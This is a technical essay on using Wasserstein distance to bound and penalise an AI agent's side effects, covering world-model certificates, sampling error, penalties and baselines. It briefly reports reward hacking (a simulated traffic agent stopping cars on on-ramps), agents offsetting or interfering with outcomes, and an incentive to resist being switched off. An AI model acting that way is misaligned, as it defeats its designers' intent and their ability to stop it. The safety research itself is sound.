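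An agent may also visit states that are rare in the data. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a safety filter that estimates the model's prediction error while a robot is operating and becomes more cautious as the error grows. The filter made robots safer in simulations and on hardware, but the paper describes it as reactive and without a formal guarantee. The paper's theorem assumes that runs in deployment resemble the calibration runs, which may be false if the filter triggers recovery actions missing from the calibration data.

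### The complete certificate

Combining the recursion, the model errors and duality gives a statement that a verifier could issue:

The bound requires that the model's state include everything the true reward depends on and everything that influences those things, and that this reward be L-Lipschitz under the ground metric d. The agent in use must be the one the verifier analysed, and the world with the agent and the baseline world must start from the same distribution. In the model, one baseline step must multiply the distance between any two states by at most K, and one step with the agent must end within δ of one baseline step, from every state and after any history. Real steps must always be within Δ_A of the model with the agent and within Δ_B under the baseline. If all these conditions hold, then at every time t up to T, the agent changes the expected reward by at most L(δ + Δ_A + Δ_B)(1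 + K + … + K^{t−1}).

For the ball in the bowl, with L = 1 per metre and model errors of 0.02 metres, the limit is 1.4 at every time up to step 50. A proof checker can confirm K and δ, since both are properties of the model. Δ_A and Δ_B depend on measurements, so if they hold with only 95% confidence, the conclusion holds with at most 95% confidence. L is a judgement about what people value. Calculations within the model cannot confirm that the model's state includes everything relevant.

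### If the model leaves something out

Suppose a model tracks the position of a vase on a shelf but not the screws that hold the shelf up. A robot loosens a screw a little at each of ten steps, and then the shelf falls and the vase drops 1.5 metres. In the model, turning a screw changes nothing, so δ = 0. The baseline data contain only shelves with tight screws, and the model predicts those perfectly. A verifier who took both model errors to be zero would certify that the robot has no impact.

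The proof is valid, but its assumption about the model error is false. Once the screws are loose, the vase's position no longer determines the probabilities of its next position, and the model's error jumps from zero to 1.5 metres. More baseline data would not reveal this, because the screws stay tight unless the robot turns them. If someone also cares about the screws themselves, the bound misses that loss, starting with the first turn. Turning screws uses none of the robot's allowance, so an impact limit does not discourage it.

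Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to include every future effect that matters to the safety specification and, where feasible, to overestimate those effects. In the shelf example, the model could allow the shelf to fall at any step after the robot touches it. The certified bound would then be at least 1.5 metres for any plan in which the robot touches the shelf, so a robot with a limit below 1.5 metres would have to leave it alone. Whoever builds the model still has to realise that the robot could bring the shelf down.

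## How the number of state dimensions limits the bound

A verifier may have only a simulator too complicated to analyse, or records of real rooms with and without the robot. The obvious method is then to collect N states from runs with the agent and N from baseline runs, and to calculate the Wasserstein-1 distance (W₁) between P̂ and Q̂, the distributions that give each sampled state probability 1/N. When states have many coordinates, W₁(P̂, Q̂) can be far from W₁(P, Q), the distance between the true distributions.

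### Samples cannot fill a cube

From here on, d on its own is the number of dimensions, while d(x, y) is still the ground distance. Suppose P is uniform over a cube of side 1, and the distance between two states is their largest difference in any coordinate, so no two states are more than 1 apart. The states within r of a sampled point have volume at most (2r)ᵈ, so at most N(2r)ᵈ of the probability lies within r of any sample. To turn P into P̂, all the probability has to travel at least as far as the nearest sample. The average distance is therefore at least

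$$W_1(P, \hat P) \ge \int_0^{r^*} \big(1 - N(2r)^d\big)\, dr = \frac{d}{2(d+1)}\, N^{-1/d}, \qquad r^* = \tfrac{1}{2} N^{-1/d}.$$

For 10,000 samples this is 0.18 in 10 dimensions and 0.41 in 50, however the points are chosen. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove lower bounds that hold for every distribution on N points, so no choice of points or weights can beat the rate. Dudley showed in the 1960s that random samples achieve it. According to a summary in Kim and Kwon (2026), *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, the expected error falls as N^(−1/2) in one dimension, at almost that rate in two, and as N^(−1/d) from three dimensions on.

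*Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) gives constants for the upper bound. For any distribution on the cube, its formula gives an expected error with N samples of at most 1.81 · N^(−1/10) in 10 dimensions and 1.95 · N^(−1/50) in 50. Together, the upper and lower bounds give a range for the number of samples needed for an expected error of 0.1.

| Dimensions | Needed for the uniform distribution, at least | Enough for any distribution |
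|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 | 51,000 |
| 10 | 3.8 million | 3.8 trillion |
| 50 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁶⁴ |

Halving the error in d dimensions takes 2ᵈ times as many samples, or about 1,000 times as many in 10 dimensions and 10¹⁵ times as many in 50. A different way of estimating W₁(P, Q) would not help much. *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* (Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2019) proves that the distance between the samples is a nearly optimal estimate in high dimensions, unless the distributions have special structure.

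### A harmless agent appears to have an impact

If the agent does nothing, P = Q and the true distance is zero. But each state in one sample still has to move at least as far as the nearest state in the other. By the calculation above, the expected estimate from 10,000 uniform samples each from P and Q is at least 0.18 in 10 dimensions and 0.41 in 50. Untouched copies of a random SafeLife world got positive scores for the same reason.

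The estimate is too high on average for other agents too. By duality, it is the largest difference in average reward between the two samples, over all 1-Lipschitz rewards. The expected value of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expected values, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_1(\hat P, \hat Q)\big] \ge W_1(P, Q).$$

*The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (Hung, 2026) measured this bias for political scientists, who use W₁ to compare the opinions of groups. The average distance between two samples from the same uniform distribution was positive at every sample size from 20 to 2,000, and it grew as the number of dimensions rose from one to three. Bootstrapping, which draws new samples from those already collected, does not remove the bias, because it reproduces the noise in the original samples.

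Subtracting the noise tends to replace an overestimate with an underestimate. A verifier could collect a second baseline sample and subtract the distance between the two baseline samples from the estimate. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) studies corrections of this kind for the Wasserstein-2 distance and shows that the corrected estimate is at most the true distance on average. The same holds for W₁ by the triangle inequality, so the correction tends to make an agent look safer than it is.

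Hung recommends a permutation test. It pools the samples, randomly reassigns the states to two groups many times, and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the original groups. When both samples came from the same distribution, the test reported a difference about 5% of the time, as intended. But when the samples came from uniform distributions over two squares of side 1, one shifted by 0.05 in both directions, the test detected the difference in only 25% of trials. The test can show that an agent has some impact, but it would miss many agents with a real impact, and it gives no upper bound on how large that impact is.

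For a safety limit, an overestimate is the less dangerous error, and it even leads to a valid bound. Let D be the largest distance between two states. Replacing one sampled state changes the estimate by at most D/N, so by McDiarmid's inequality the estimate rarely falls far below its own average, however many dimensions there are. (Weed and Bach use the same inequality for a single sample.) Since that average is at least W₁(P, Q), the following holds with probability at least 1 − α when all the samples are independent:

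$$W_1(P, Q) \le W_1(\hat P, \hat Q) + D\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}}.$$

With D = 1, 10,000 samples of each kind and 99% confidence, the last term is 0.021. An agent that does nothing in the 50-dimensional cube still gets a bound of about 0.43 or more, so it fails any limit below that. With too many dimensions, this check rejects safe agents, whereas the trained critics described earlier could let dangerous ones pass.

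### Fewer dimensions than coordinates

Real states rarely fill every dimension of the state space. A camera image of a robot arm may have 10,000 pixels, but if the arm has three joints and nothing else moves, the possible images form a three-dimensional surface. Weed and Bach show that the sampling error depends on this intrinsic dimension instead of the number of pixels. To define it, they count the balls of diameter ε needed to cover almost all the probability. If this count grows as ε^(−s) as ε shrinks, and s is above 2, the error from N samples falls roughly as N^(−1/s).

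The error can fall faster while it is still large. Suppose that D = 1 and that the world always ends up within a small distance Δ of one of m typical states. At a coarse scale, learning the distribution then only means learning m probabilities. For N up to m/(4Δ²), Weed and Bach prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_1(\hat P, P)\big] \le 12\sqrt{m/N}$$

in any number of dimensions. With 10 typical states and Δ = 0.005, for example, 100,000 samples give an expected error of at most 0.12. The slow rate may return once the error is small enough for differences within the clusters to matter, so a strict impact limit benefits less from this effect than a loose one.

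A guarantee based on intrinsic dimension also requires knowing that dimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances* (Block, Jia and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from how quickly W₁ between two samples from the same distribution falls as both samples grow. If making both samples eight times larger halves the distance, the estimated dimension is log 8 / log 2 = 3. The paper proves that the estimate is accurate for states exactly on a smooth surface if the samples are large enough, but the required size grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. In samples of up to 2,048 images of the handwritten digit 7, the ordinary Wasserstein distance was not yet falling at a steady rate.

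Noise is a more basic problem, because if it moves states even slightly off the low-dimensional surface, any consistent estimate of the dimension will rise to the full number of coordinates with enough samples. The agent may also bring about states that the baseline never produces, so the dimension may be low without the agent but high with it.

### Bounds calculated from the data

Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti (2026), in *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance*, do not assume an intrinsic dimension. They use one set of samples to find clusters and draw a region around each cluster's centre, with one more region for the rest of the space. They then count how many of a second, independent set of samples fall into each region, which gives a confidence interval for the region's true probability. Among all the distributions compatible with these intervals,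 they use optimisation to find the one farthest in Wasserstein distance from the cluster approximation. They calculate this distance using only transport plans that leave as much probability as possible in its own region, which makes the problem solvable and the result an upper bound.

A worst-case rate must hold even for distributions spread evenly over the cube, but if the samples are concentrated, the counts in each region rule out such distributions. Using more regions makes the approximation finer but leaves fewer samples in each, which widens the intervals. The best number of regions therefore depends on the amount of data.

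The researchers tested the method on gas turbine emissions measurements, MiniBooNE particle physics data, and OCTMNIST medical images. They scaled the data to a cube of side 1 and used Euclidean distance, so two states can be up to √d apart, where d is the number of state dimensions. The worst-case bounds use Fournier's constants.

| Data set | Dimensions | Samples | Bound from the data | Worst-case bound | Largest possible distance |
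|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 11 | 31,733 | 0.76 | 2.96 | 3.3 |
| MiniBooNE | 50 | 125,064 | 0.53 | 11.77 | 7.1 |
| OCTMNIST | 784 | 92,477 | 6.92 | 58.87 | 28 |

These bounds are on the Wasserstein-2 distance, so they also bound W₁. For MiniBooNE and OCTMNIST, the worst-case bound is larger than the largest possible distance, so it gives no information. The bound from the data is 7.5% of the largest possible distance for MiniBooNE, which is small for 50 dimensions. For the OCTMNIST images it is about a quarter, which is too loose for most purposes.

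An impact bound includes this error once for each world. If both distributions were as easy to learn as MiniBooNE, the bound for any agent would be at least 1.06, which is 15% of the largest possible distance.

### Running both worlds with the same random events

With a simulator, the verifier can use a much better method. It runs the simulator twice with the same random inputs, once under the baseline, ending in state X₁, and once with the agent, ending in state Y₁. Repeating this with fresh inputs gives N independent pairs. The bounds proved earlier from a model's equations also used shared random inputs, but here the verifier only has to run the model.

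The pairs are draws from a coupling of Q and P, so their expected distance is at least W₁(P, Q). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of N independent numbers between 0 and D is likely to fall below its expected value. With probability at least 1 − α,

$$W_1(P, Q) \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(X_i, Y_i) + D\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2N}}.$$

With D = 1, 10,000 pairs and 99% confidence, the margin for sampling error is 0.015. This margin doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, because the verifier averages one number per pair and never has to reconstruct either distribution. An agent that does nothing gives a distance of zero in every pair, so its bound is 0.015 even in 50 dimensions. A direct calculation gives a tighter bound. If all 10,000 pairs show zero distance, then with 99% confidence the probability of a nonzero distance is below 0.0005, and so is W₁.

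*Bounding Wasserstein distance with couplings* (2021) uses the same kind of average to compare the long-run behavior of two random processes. It simulates them together, discards the early steps, and averages the distance between them over the remaining steps and several independent repetitions.

The verifier can cover 50 time steps at once by dividing α by 50, which raises the margin only from 0.015 to 0.021. But the margin is proportional to D, so if the robot could carry a box a kilometre away, the margin is 15 metres unless the designer caps the ground distance. The method bounds the impact only in the simulator. Nobody can rerun a real day with the same gusts of wind and customers, so the verifier still has to add the model's errors.

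### Chaotic worlds make the paired bound loose

Shared random inputs help only while the two runs stay similar. For example, a pointer starts at a uniformly random position on a dial with a circumference of 1, and in one run the agent shifts it by one millionth. At each step, the pointer's clockwise distance from the top doubles, wrapping around the dial if necessary. The position stays uniformly random in both runs, so W₁ between the two distributions is zero at every step. But when the runs share the same random start, the gap between their pointers doubles at each step. After 19 steps it is 0.48, and the largest possible distance is 0.5.

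The average paired distance measures how much the agent changes individual histories, even when nobody could predict the direction of the change. So by this measure, the breakfast that swung an election in Armstrong and Levinstein's example would have a large impact.

The verifier can sometimes fix this by re-pairing the final states to minimize the average distance within pairs. That minimum is W₁(P̂, Q̂), which is never more than the average over the original pairs, since those are one possible matching. Its expected value is still at least W₁(P, Q), because the proof of the upward bias does not require the two samples to be independent. Replacing one run now changes a state in both samples, so the margin doubles to 0.03 for D = 1. On the dial, the new average distance is typically less than 0.01, instead of 0.48. In a chaotic world with 50 dimensions, though, most states have no close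 match in the other sample, so the bound stays large.

### Many tiny changes add up

A large number of coordinates can also make the true distance large. Compare two agents in a world with a million coordinates, each between 0 and 1. One shifts every coordinate by 0.001, and the other shifts a single coordinate by 1.

| Ground distance | Shift of 0.001 in every coordinate | Shift of 1 in one coordinate |
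|---|---|---|
| Sum of the differences | 1,000 | 1 |
| Euclidean | 1 | 1 |
| Largest difference | 0.001 | 1 |
| Average difference | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The sum of the coordinate differences covers someone who cares about every coordinate at full slope, so a slight disturbance of the air can outweigh the loss of a vase. It also raises D to a million, which makes the margin from 10,000 pairs about 15,000. The largest difference avoids both problems, but it covers only rewards whose slopes over all coordinates add up to at most 1, so someone who cares equally about a million things can care about each only a millionth as much. The average difference keeps D at 1, but losing any single thing barely changes the distance.

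### How many rewards a sample would need

Sampling rewards instead of states has the same difficulty. Dividing each edge of the same cube, with side 1 and the largest coordinate difference as the distance, into four makes m = 4ᵈ cells. In each cell, a reward can either rise from 0 at the boundary to 1/8 at the centre or fall to −1/8. All 2ᵐ combinations are 1-Lipschitz, and any two of them differ by 1/4 at the centre of some cell, so no single reward can be within 0.1 of both. A list with a member within 0.1 of every 1-Lipschitz reward must therefore have at least 2ᵐ members. That is about 2 × 10¹⁹ in three dimensions, and a number with more than 300,000 digits in ten. For a general error ε, the number of rewards needed grows exponentially in (1/ε)ᵈ.

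Even a list of rewards that only has to detect half of an agent's impact must grow exponentially with the number of cells, m. Suppose that in each cell the agent moves probability 1/m a distance of 1/8, either from the boundary to the centre or from the centre to the boundary. The reward that rises in the direction of movement in every cell changes by 1/8 in expectation, so W₁ is 1/8. For any other reward, gains in some cells partly cancel losses in others. If the directions are random, Hoeffding's inequality shows that a given reward detects at least half of the impact with probability at most 2e^(−m/8). A list that always detects at least half therefore needs at least e^(m/8)/2 rewards. In ten dimensions, a list of 30 rewards would almost always detect less than 1% of such an agent's impact.

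### Narrower reward classes

A designer who has only independent samples can reduce the error by giving up some rewards.

| Replacement for W₁ | Sampling error falls as | Rewards it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ between k chosen features | N^(−1/k), for k ≥ 3 | Those that depend on anything else |
| Sliced distance | N^(−1/2) | Those that are steep in one direction |
| Smoothed distance | N^(−1/2), with a factor that depends on d | Those that depend on fine detail |
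| Largest change over smoother rewards | N^(−β/d), or N^(−1/2) if β > d/2 | Those with sharp corners |

The simplest approach is to choose features, such as SafeLife's densities on a two-dimensional grid. If the agent's effects lie within a few unknown directions, the designer may not have to choose. Niles-Weed and Rigollet show that the error in this case depends on the number of those directions, although they conjecture that no fast algorithm can achieve this error. The verifier would also have to prove that the agent has no effect in any other direction.

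The sliced distance projects the states onto lines in every direction and averages the one-dimensional distances. It covers rewards that are averages of 1-Lipschitz functions, each of which depends only on the position along one line. If the agent shifts every state by 1 in the same direction in a 50-dimensional space, the sliced distance is only about 0.11, because most lines are nearly perpendicular to the shift. Someone who cares about that direction could lose 1, about nine times as much.

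The smoothed distance adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate before comparing the distributions, which blurs the rewards in the same way. *Limit Distribution Theory for the Smooth 1-Wasserstein Distance with Applications* (Sadhu, Goldfeld and Kato, 2021) notes that it differs from W₁ by at most 2σ√d, so adding 2σ√d restores the guarantee for every Lipschitz reward. But the paper's bound on the sampling error contains the factor σ^(1−d/2). Limiting the difference from W₁ to 0.1 in 10 dimensions requires a σ of about 0.016, which makes this factor about 16 million. With the same limit in 50 dimensions, the factor is about 4 × 10⁵¹.

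The last option is to require the slope of a reward to change gradually as well. Block and colleagues show that the error falls as N^(−β/d) for rewards of smoothness β, where β = 1 corresponds to the Lipschitz class and β = 2 also limits how fast the slope changes. With β = 2, halving the error in 10 dimensions takes 32 times as many samples instead of about 1,000, but in 50 dimensions it takes about 34 million times as many. This class also excludes some ordinary rewards. For example, if someone wants a key on its hook and minds each centimetre of distance from it equally, their reward has a sharp corner at the hook. The ramps that extended the bound to threshold events are excluded too, because they also have corners.

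## Using the distance as a penalty or a limit on behaviour

A verifier can use the Wasserstein-1 distance (W₁) to check an existing policy. A designer can also use it to choose a policy, either by forbidding any policy whose distance from the baseline exceeds a limit ε, or by subtracting λ · W₁ from the agent's reward. The penalty weight λ has an exact meaning for W₁, whereas designers find it by trial and error in most impact measures.

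### What a penalty guarantees

Let R̃ be the proxy reward, which is the one the designer wrote down, and let R be the true reward. P is the state distribution with the agent and Q the baseline distribution, or the corresponding occupancy distributions if reward accumulates over time. Suppose the error g = R − R̃ is λ-Lipschitz. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_P[R] - \mathbb{E}_Q[R] &= \mathbb{E}_P[\tilde R] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\tilde R] + \big(\mathbb{E}_P[g] - \mathbb{E}_Q[g]\big) \\
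&\ge \mathbb{E}_P[\tilde R] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\tilde R] - \lambda\, W_1(P, Q).
\end{aligned}$$

By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, some λ-Lipschitz error makes the two sides equal. The last line is therefore the smallest improvement over the baseline consistent with what the designer knows. The baseline's proxy reward doesn't depend on what the agent does, so a policy that maximises proxy reward minus λ · W₁ also maximises this guaranteed improvement. If the agent can imitate the baseline, it can guarantee an improvement of at least zero, so the best policy never does worse than the baseline.

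Only the difference between the proxy reward and the true reward has to be Lipschitz. The proxy reward can jump at a threshold, as long as the true reward jumps by the same amount in the same place.

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel to a door 2 metres away. Under the direct plan, it pushes a chair 4 metres out of the way and earns a proxy reward of 10. Under the careful plan, it goes around the chair, arrives later and earns 8. The ground distance is the number of metres the parcel moves plus the number the chair moves. If the robot does nothing, neither object moves.

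| Plan | Proxy reward | W₁ | Guaranteed improvement, λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct | 10 | 6 | 8.8 | 4 | −20 |
| Careful | 8 | 2 | 7.6 | 6 | −2 |

The careful plan is best when λ is between 0.5 and 4. With λ = 1, the worst case is someone who loses 1 for every metre that either object moves. The baseline here is a single state x₀, so W₁ is the expected distance from x₀. The penalised robot therefore behaves like an ordinary robot with the reward R̃(x) − λ d(x, x₀).

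The inequality holds for every policy, so training doesn't have to find the best one. But the inequality requires the true W₁ or an upper bound on it. If a trained critic's estimate is a tenth of the true distance, a λ of 1 has the effect of a λ of 0.1, and the robot pushes the chair.

### Penalties and adversarial rewards

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a more general result. They consider any objective that is a concave function of the occupancy distribution, which includes a reward minus a convex penalty. Maximising it is equivalent to a game against an adversary who picks the reward and pays a price that depends on the choice. The resulting policy is also optimal, with no penalty at all, for the reward the adversary picks. With λ · W₁ as the penalty, their theorem becomes

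$$\max_{P}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\tilde R] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\tilde R] - \lambda W_1(P,Q)\Big\} = \inf_{R}\Big\{\max_{P}\, \mathbb{E}_P[R] - \mathbb{E}_Q[R]\Big\},$$

where R ranges over the rewards that differ from R̃ by a λ-Lipschitz function. On the left, the agent commits to a policy before the adversary chooses. On the right, the adversary chooses first and the agent responds. The two sides are equal, so the agent would gain nothing in the worst case from learning the true reward in advance. In the parcel example with λ = 1, both sides are 6.

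Husain and colleagues work out the Lipschitz case for imitation learning, where the agent has no reward and tries to match an expert's behaviour, so the expert's distribution replaces Q. Their experiments instead used an entropy penalty, which favours random behaviour. They trained agents on corrupted rewards in two simulated control tasks and tested them on the true rewards. A moderate penalty improved performance, but a large one made it worse.

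Other penalties protect against other errors. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) describes the set of rewards covered by penalties based on Kullback–Leibler and related divergences. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) studies an adversary with one budget for the whole reward function. Earlier methods often gave the adversary a separate budget in each state, which can make the agent too cautious. A Lipschitz limit also links states, since an error in one state restricts the errors in nearby states. Gadot and colleagues' penalty, however, is a norm of the occupancy distribution, with no baseline. With the Euclidean norm, an agent that stays in one state and repeats one action receives twice the penalty of one that divides its time equally among four state–action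 pairs. This penalty can therefore discourage inaction, which is the opposite of what an impact measure should do.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under a reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, optimise for the worst true reward that has this correlation. If we scale both rewards to have variance 1 under the reference policy, and the proxy to have mean 0, the true reward improves by at least

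$$r\, \mathbb{E}_P[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\, \sqrt{\chi^2(P \,\|\, Q) - \mathbb{E}_P[\tilde R]^2}.$$

Here χ² is the average squared relative change in probability, taken under Q. For r = 0.8, a proxy reward of 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2. This bound suits a reference policy that already does the task, such as human driving. In a traffic simulation from *Correlated Proxies*, an agent that exploited its proxy stopped cars indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers rarely do. But if the reference is inaction, both χ² and the Kullback–Leibler divergence are infinite once the robot moves the parcel, while W₁ stays finite.

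*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also uses a Wasserstein penalty, in this case to keep a language model close to a reference model during training. The ground distance is small between words of similar meaning. In dialogue tests, models trained this way gave better answers than models trained with Kullback–Leibler penalties. The Wasserstein distance here compares probabilities of words, so it does not limit what the words cause people to do.

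### Useful work has a minimum impact

Suppose the task reward is L-Lipschitz and the agent has to raise its expected value by G. Duality allows a rise of at most L · W₁, so

$$W_1(P, Q) \ge \frac{G}{L}.$$

*A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (2026) uses the same inequality in the other direction, to bound how far an expected value can fall when the true distribution is within a given distance of the estimated one.

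If the reward for the parcel rises by 5 per metre, a gain of 10 requires a W₁ of at least 2 metres. With a limit of 1 metre, the robot can gain at most 5. A reward that jumps at a threshold has no finite Lipschitz constant, so there is no minimum W₁ for a given gain.

A penalty with λ ≥ L makes inaction optimal, because no gain can exceed L · W₁. So a penalty is useful only if the proxy reward is steeper than the error the designer fears. The careful plan stops being worthwhile at λ = 4, where the penalty cancels its gain of 8 over a distance of 2.

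Limits have a similar problem. For the task reward to rise by G, the limit must be at least G/L, which also allows some other L-Lipschitz reward to fall by G. The guarantee is more informative when the interests it protects are less steep than the task reward. If the task reward can rise by 5 per metre and nobody else loses more than 0.5 per metre, a limit of 2 metres allows a gain of 10 and a loss of at most 1.

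A penalty doesn't set a fixed limit, because a large enough proxy reward can pay for any impact. But if the range of the proxy reward is B, any policy that scores at least as well as inaction has

$$W_1(P,Q) \le \frac{B}{\lambda}.$$

For B = 10 and λ = 1, the distance is at most 10. A designer who wants a stricter limit has to raise λ or impose the limit directly.

Simple side-effect penalties have also reduced performance in experiments. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents in SafeLife with penalties of various strengths, and almost all of them made the agents perform worse. On one difficult task, even mild penalties almost completely stopped the agent from finding the exit, without making it safer. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, an online post, says that a method must not block every high-impact side effect, since some situations require one, and that it should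 provide safety guarantees before the agent first acts in the real world. A bound proved from a world model is available in advance, but a strict bound rules out high-impact actions even when they are needed.

### Leaving the task out of the distance

The designer can give the parcel's position zero weight in the ground metric. The careful plan then has no impact, the direct plan has an impact of 4, and the robot chooses the careful plan for any λ above 0.5.

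But the guarantee now covers only people who agree with the proxy reward about the parcel. If the proxy rewards getting the parcel anywhere near the door, the robot can leave it where someone will trip over it. The distance reflects the fall if the model includes people's injuries and runs long enough for the fall to happen. It doesn't reflect the inconvenience of walking around the parcel unless another variable records that inconvenience.

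The problem is worse for tasks with wide effects. The online post *low impact versus low side effects* describes a weighted distance over many variables, including films' chances of winning Oscars. If the task is to help a film win, the designer could leave out that film's chances. But bribing the jury and improving the film might raise those chances equally, and only the other variables can distinguish the two. A compromise is to lower a variable's weight instead of removing the variable. Giving the parcel a tenth of its former weight makes the task reward ten times as steep, which reduces the minimum impact to a tenth, but the penalty for misplacing the parcel also falls to a tenth.

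Another option is to keep the parcel in the metric and use a policy that already does the task safely, such as the careful plan, as the baseline. Repeating the careful plan then has no impact, and leaving the parcel in the wrong place counts as impact. The minimum G/L applies only to improvements on the careful plan. Someone has to find a safe policy first, which can be hard.

### Benefits count as impact

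Because W₁ is symmetric, curing a patient counts as much as making the same patient ill. One-way distances avoid this.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. To add invented numbers, suppose two reactions give equal production, but one releases 5 kilograms of oxygen and the other releases 2 kilograms of poison. The AI chooses the second because it releases less mass. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because the AI shuts down the plant if λ is high and still chooses the poison if it is low.

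A better ground metric solves this part of the problem. If a kilogram of poison counts ten times as much as a kilogram of oxygen, the oxygen option has an impact of 5 and the poison option has an impact of 20, so the AI chooses the oxygen. But no symmetric metric can distinguish adding poison to the air from removing it. Lindner and colleagues mention a plant that discovers how to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. An impact penalty would discourage it from doing so.

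They conclude that a measure has to include some notion of value, and that designers can misspecify this notion just as they can misspecify a reward. Victoria Krakovna, who developed relative reachability, suggested in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that designers could learn the low-impact part of a reward from human preferences. She thought keeping this part separate would make the whole reward easier to interpret.

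The advantage of symmetry is that the distance counts any money, passwords or computers an agent gathers, if the state includes them. A measure of losses may miss these gains because they may not take any options away from people at first.

### Incentives to interfere and to undo

The choice of baseline can give the agent reasons to do things nobody wants. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent resists all change. The Future of Life Institute article describes an agent that prevents people from eating food. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where sushi moves along a conveyor belt and the agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal. Agents penalised for lost reachability or for changes in attainable utility took the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state, but left it alone and did nearly as well as possible when the baseline was inaction.

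When the baseline is inaction, the agent may undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. In the earlier vase example, the agent can take the vase off the conveyor belt before it falls, collect its reward and put it back. This is consistent with the guarantee, because a proxy that rewards the agent once for lifting the vase contains no information about whether anyone wants it whole afterwards.

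*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) proposes rewarding the result instead, by giving the agent a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is whole. If the agent also receives a W₁ penalty with weight λ at each step, this works only when λ is small enough. For example, if a whole vase is at distance 10 from a broken one, keeping it whole earns a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10λ per step, so λ must be below 0.1.

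Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this remedy. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make other damage worthwhile. With λ = 0.05, for example, a reward of 1 equals the penalty for an impact of 20, and the vase accounts for only 10 of that. Many tasks also have no clear finished state, and an agent that continues to earn reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph to identify the consequences of reaching the goal and removing only the incentive to undo those, but they don't offer a solution for tasks without a goal state.

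A stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset. At each step, it compares the agent's action with doing nothing from the current state. Once the vase is safely off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there. If K, the Lipschitz constant of the baseline dynamics, is at most 1, the recursive argument used earlier shows that the expected one-step distances add up to at least W₁(P_t, Q_t). Limiting their sum then limits the total impact. But the sum can be larger than the total impact, because effects that cancel each other still add to it.

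When small differences grow over time, the stepwise penalty can miss the damage altogether. Vika gives the example of an agent dropping a vase from a tall building. Letting go moves the vase only slightly in one step, and by the time the vase hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual remedy is to extend each comparison into the future, with no further action in either world, so that the agent is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it lets go.

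The agent then has no reason to prevent harm it has already been penalised for. In another of Vika's examples, a car accelerates towards a crossing and will hit a pedestrian unless it stops at a red light. Suppose hitting the pedestrian has a distance of 100, ignoring the car's position.

| Behaviour | Stepwise penalty with later effects, divided by λ | Penalty compared with never starting, divided by λ |
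|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, then brake | 200 | 0 |
| Accelerate, then drive on | 100 | 100 |

The stepwise agent receives a penalty of 100 for accelerating, because the car would hit the pedestrian if the agent then did nothing. Braking changes this outcome again and adds another 100, so driving on gives the lower total penalty. Comparing the whole policy with inaction from the start gives the right answer here, but brings back the problem of the rescued vase. Vika also considers a hybrid that restarts the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward, which works if such rewards are rare and mark real progress.

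### Penalties that depend only on the final impact

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, study "distance-impact penalties", which are extra rewards based on a distance between states. They prove that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. A telescoping sum shows how this can happen. Let b_t be the baseline state at time t, and at each step give the agent an extra reward of λ times the old distance minus γ times the new one. Over T steps, the discounted total is

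$$\lambda \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\, d(s_t, b_t) - \gamma\, d(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \,\big] = \lambda\, d(s_0, b_0) - \lambda \gamma^T d(s_T, b_T).$$

The intermediate distances all cancel, so if both worlds start in the same state, only the final distance remains. Its expected value is at least W₁(P_T, Q_T), because running the two worlds side by side gives a coupling of P_T and Q_T. The expected value equals W₁(P_T, Q_T) if the final baseline state is certain.

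This resembles potential-based reward shaping, which speeds up learning with step-by-step hints, such as how close the agent is to its goal in a grid. The lecture notes *Reward shaping* explain that these hints leave the optimal policy unchanged. An impact penalty has to change the optimal policy, so the final term must remain. But with γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, γᵀ is only 0.0066, so the penalty almost disappears unless the designer raises λ.

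Griffin and colleagues tested their penalties in a range of grid worlds and found that the penalties could prevent side effects while still letting the agent complete its task. They also derived conditions under which an incorrectly specified penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and error bounds for when the policy does change. The penalties work with model-free learning algorithms, which don't need a model of the world.

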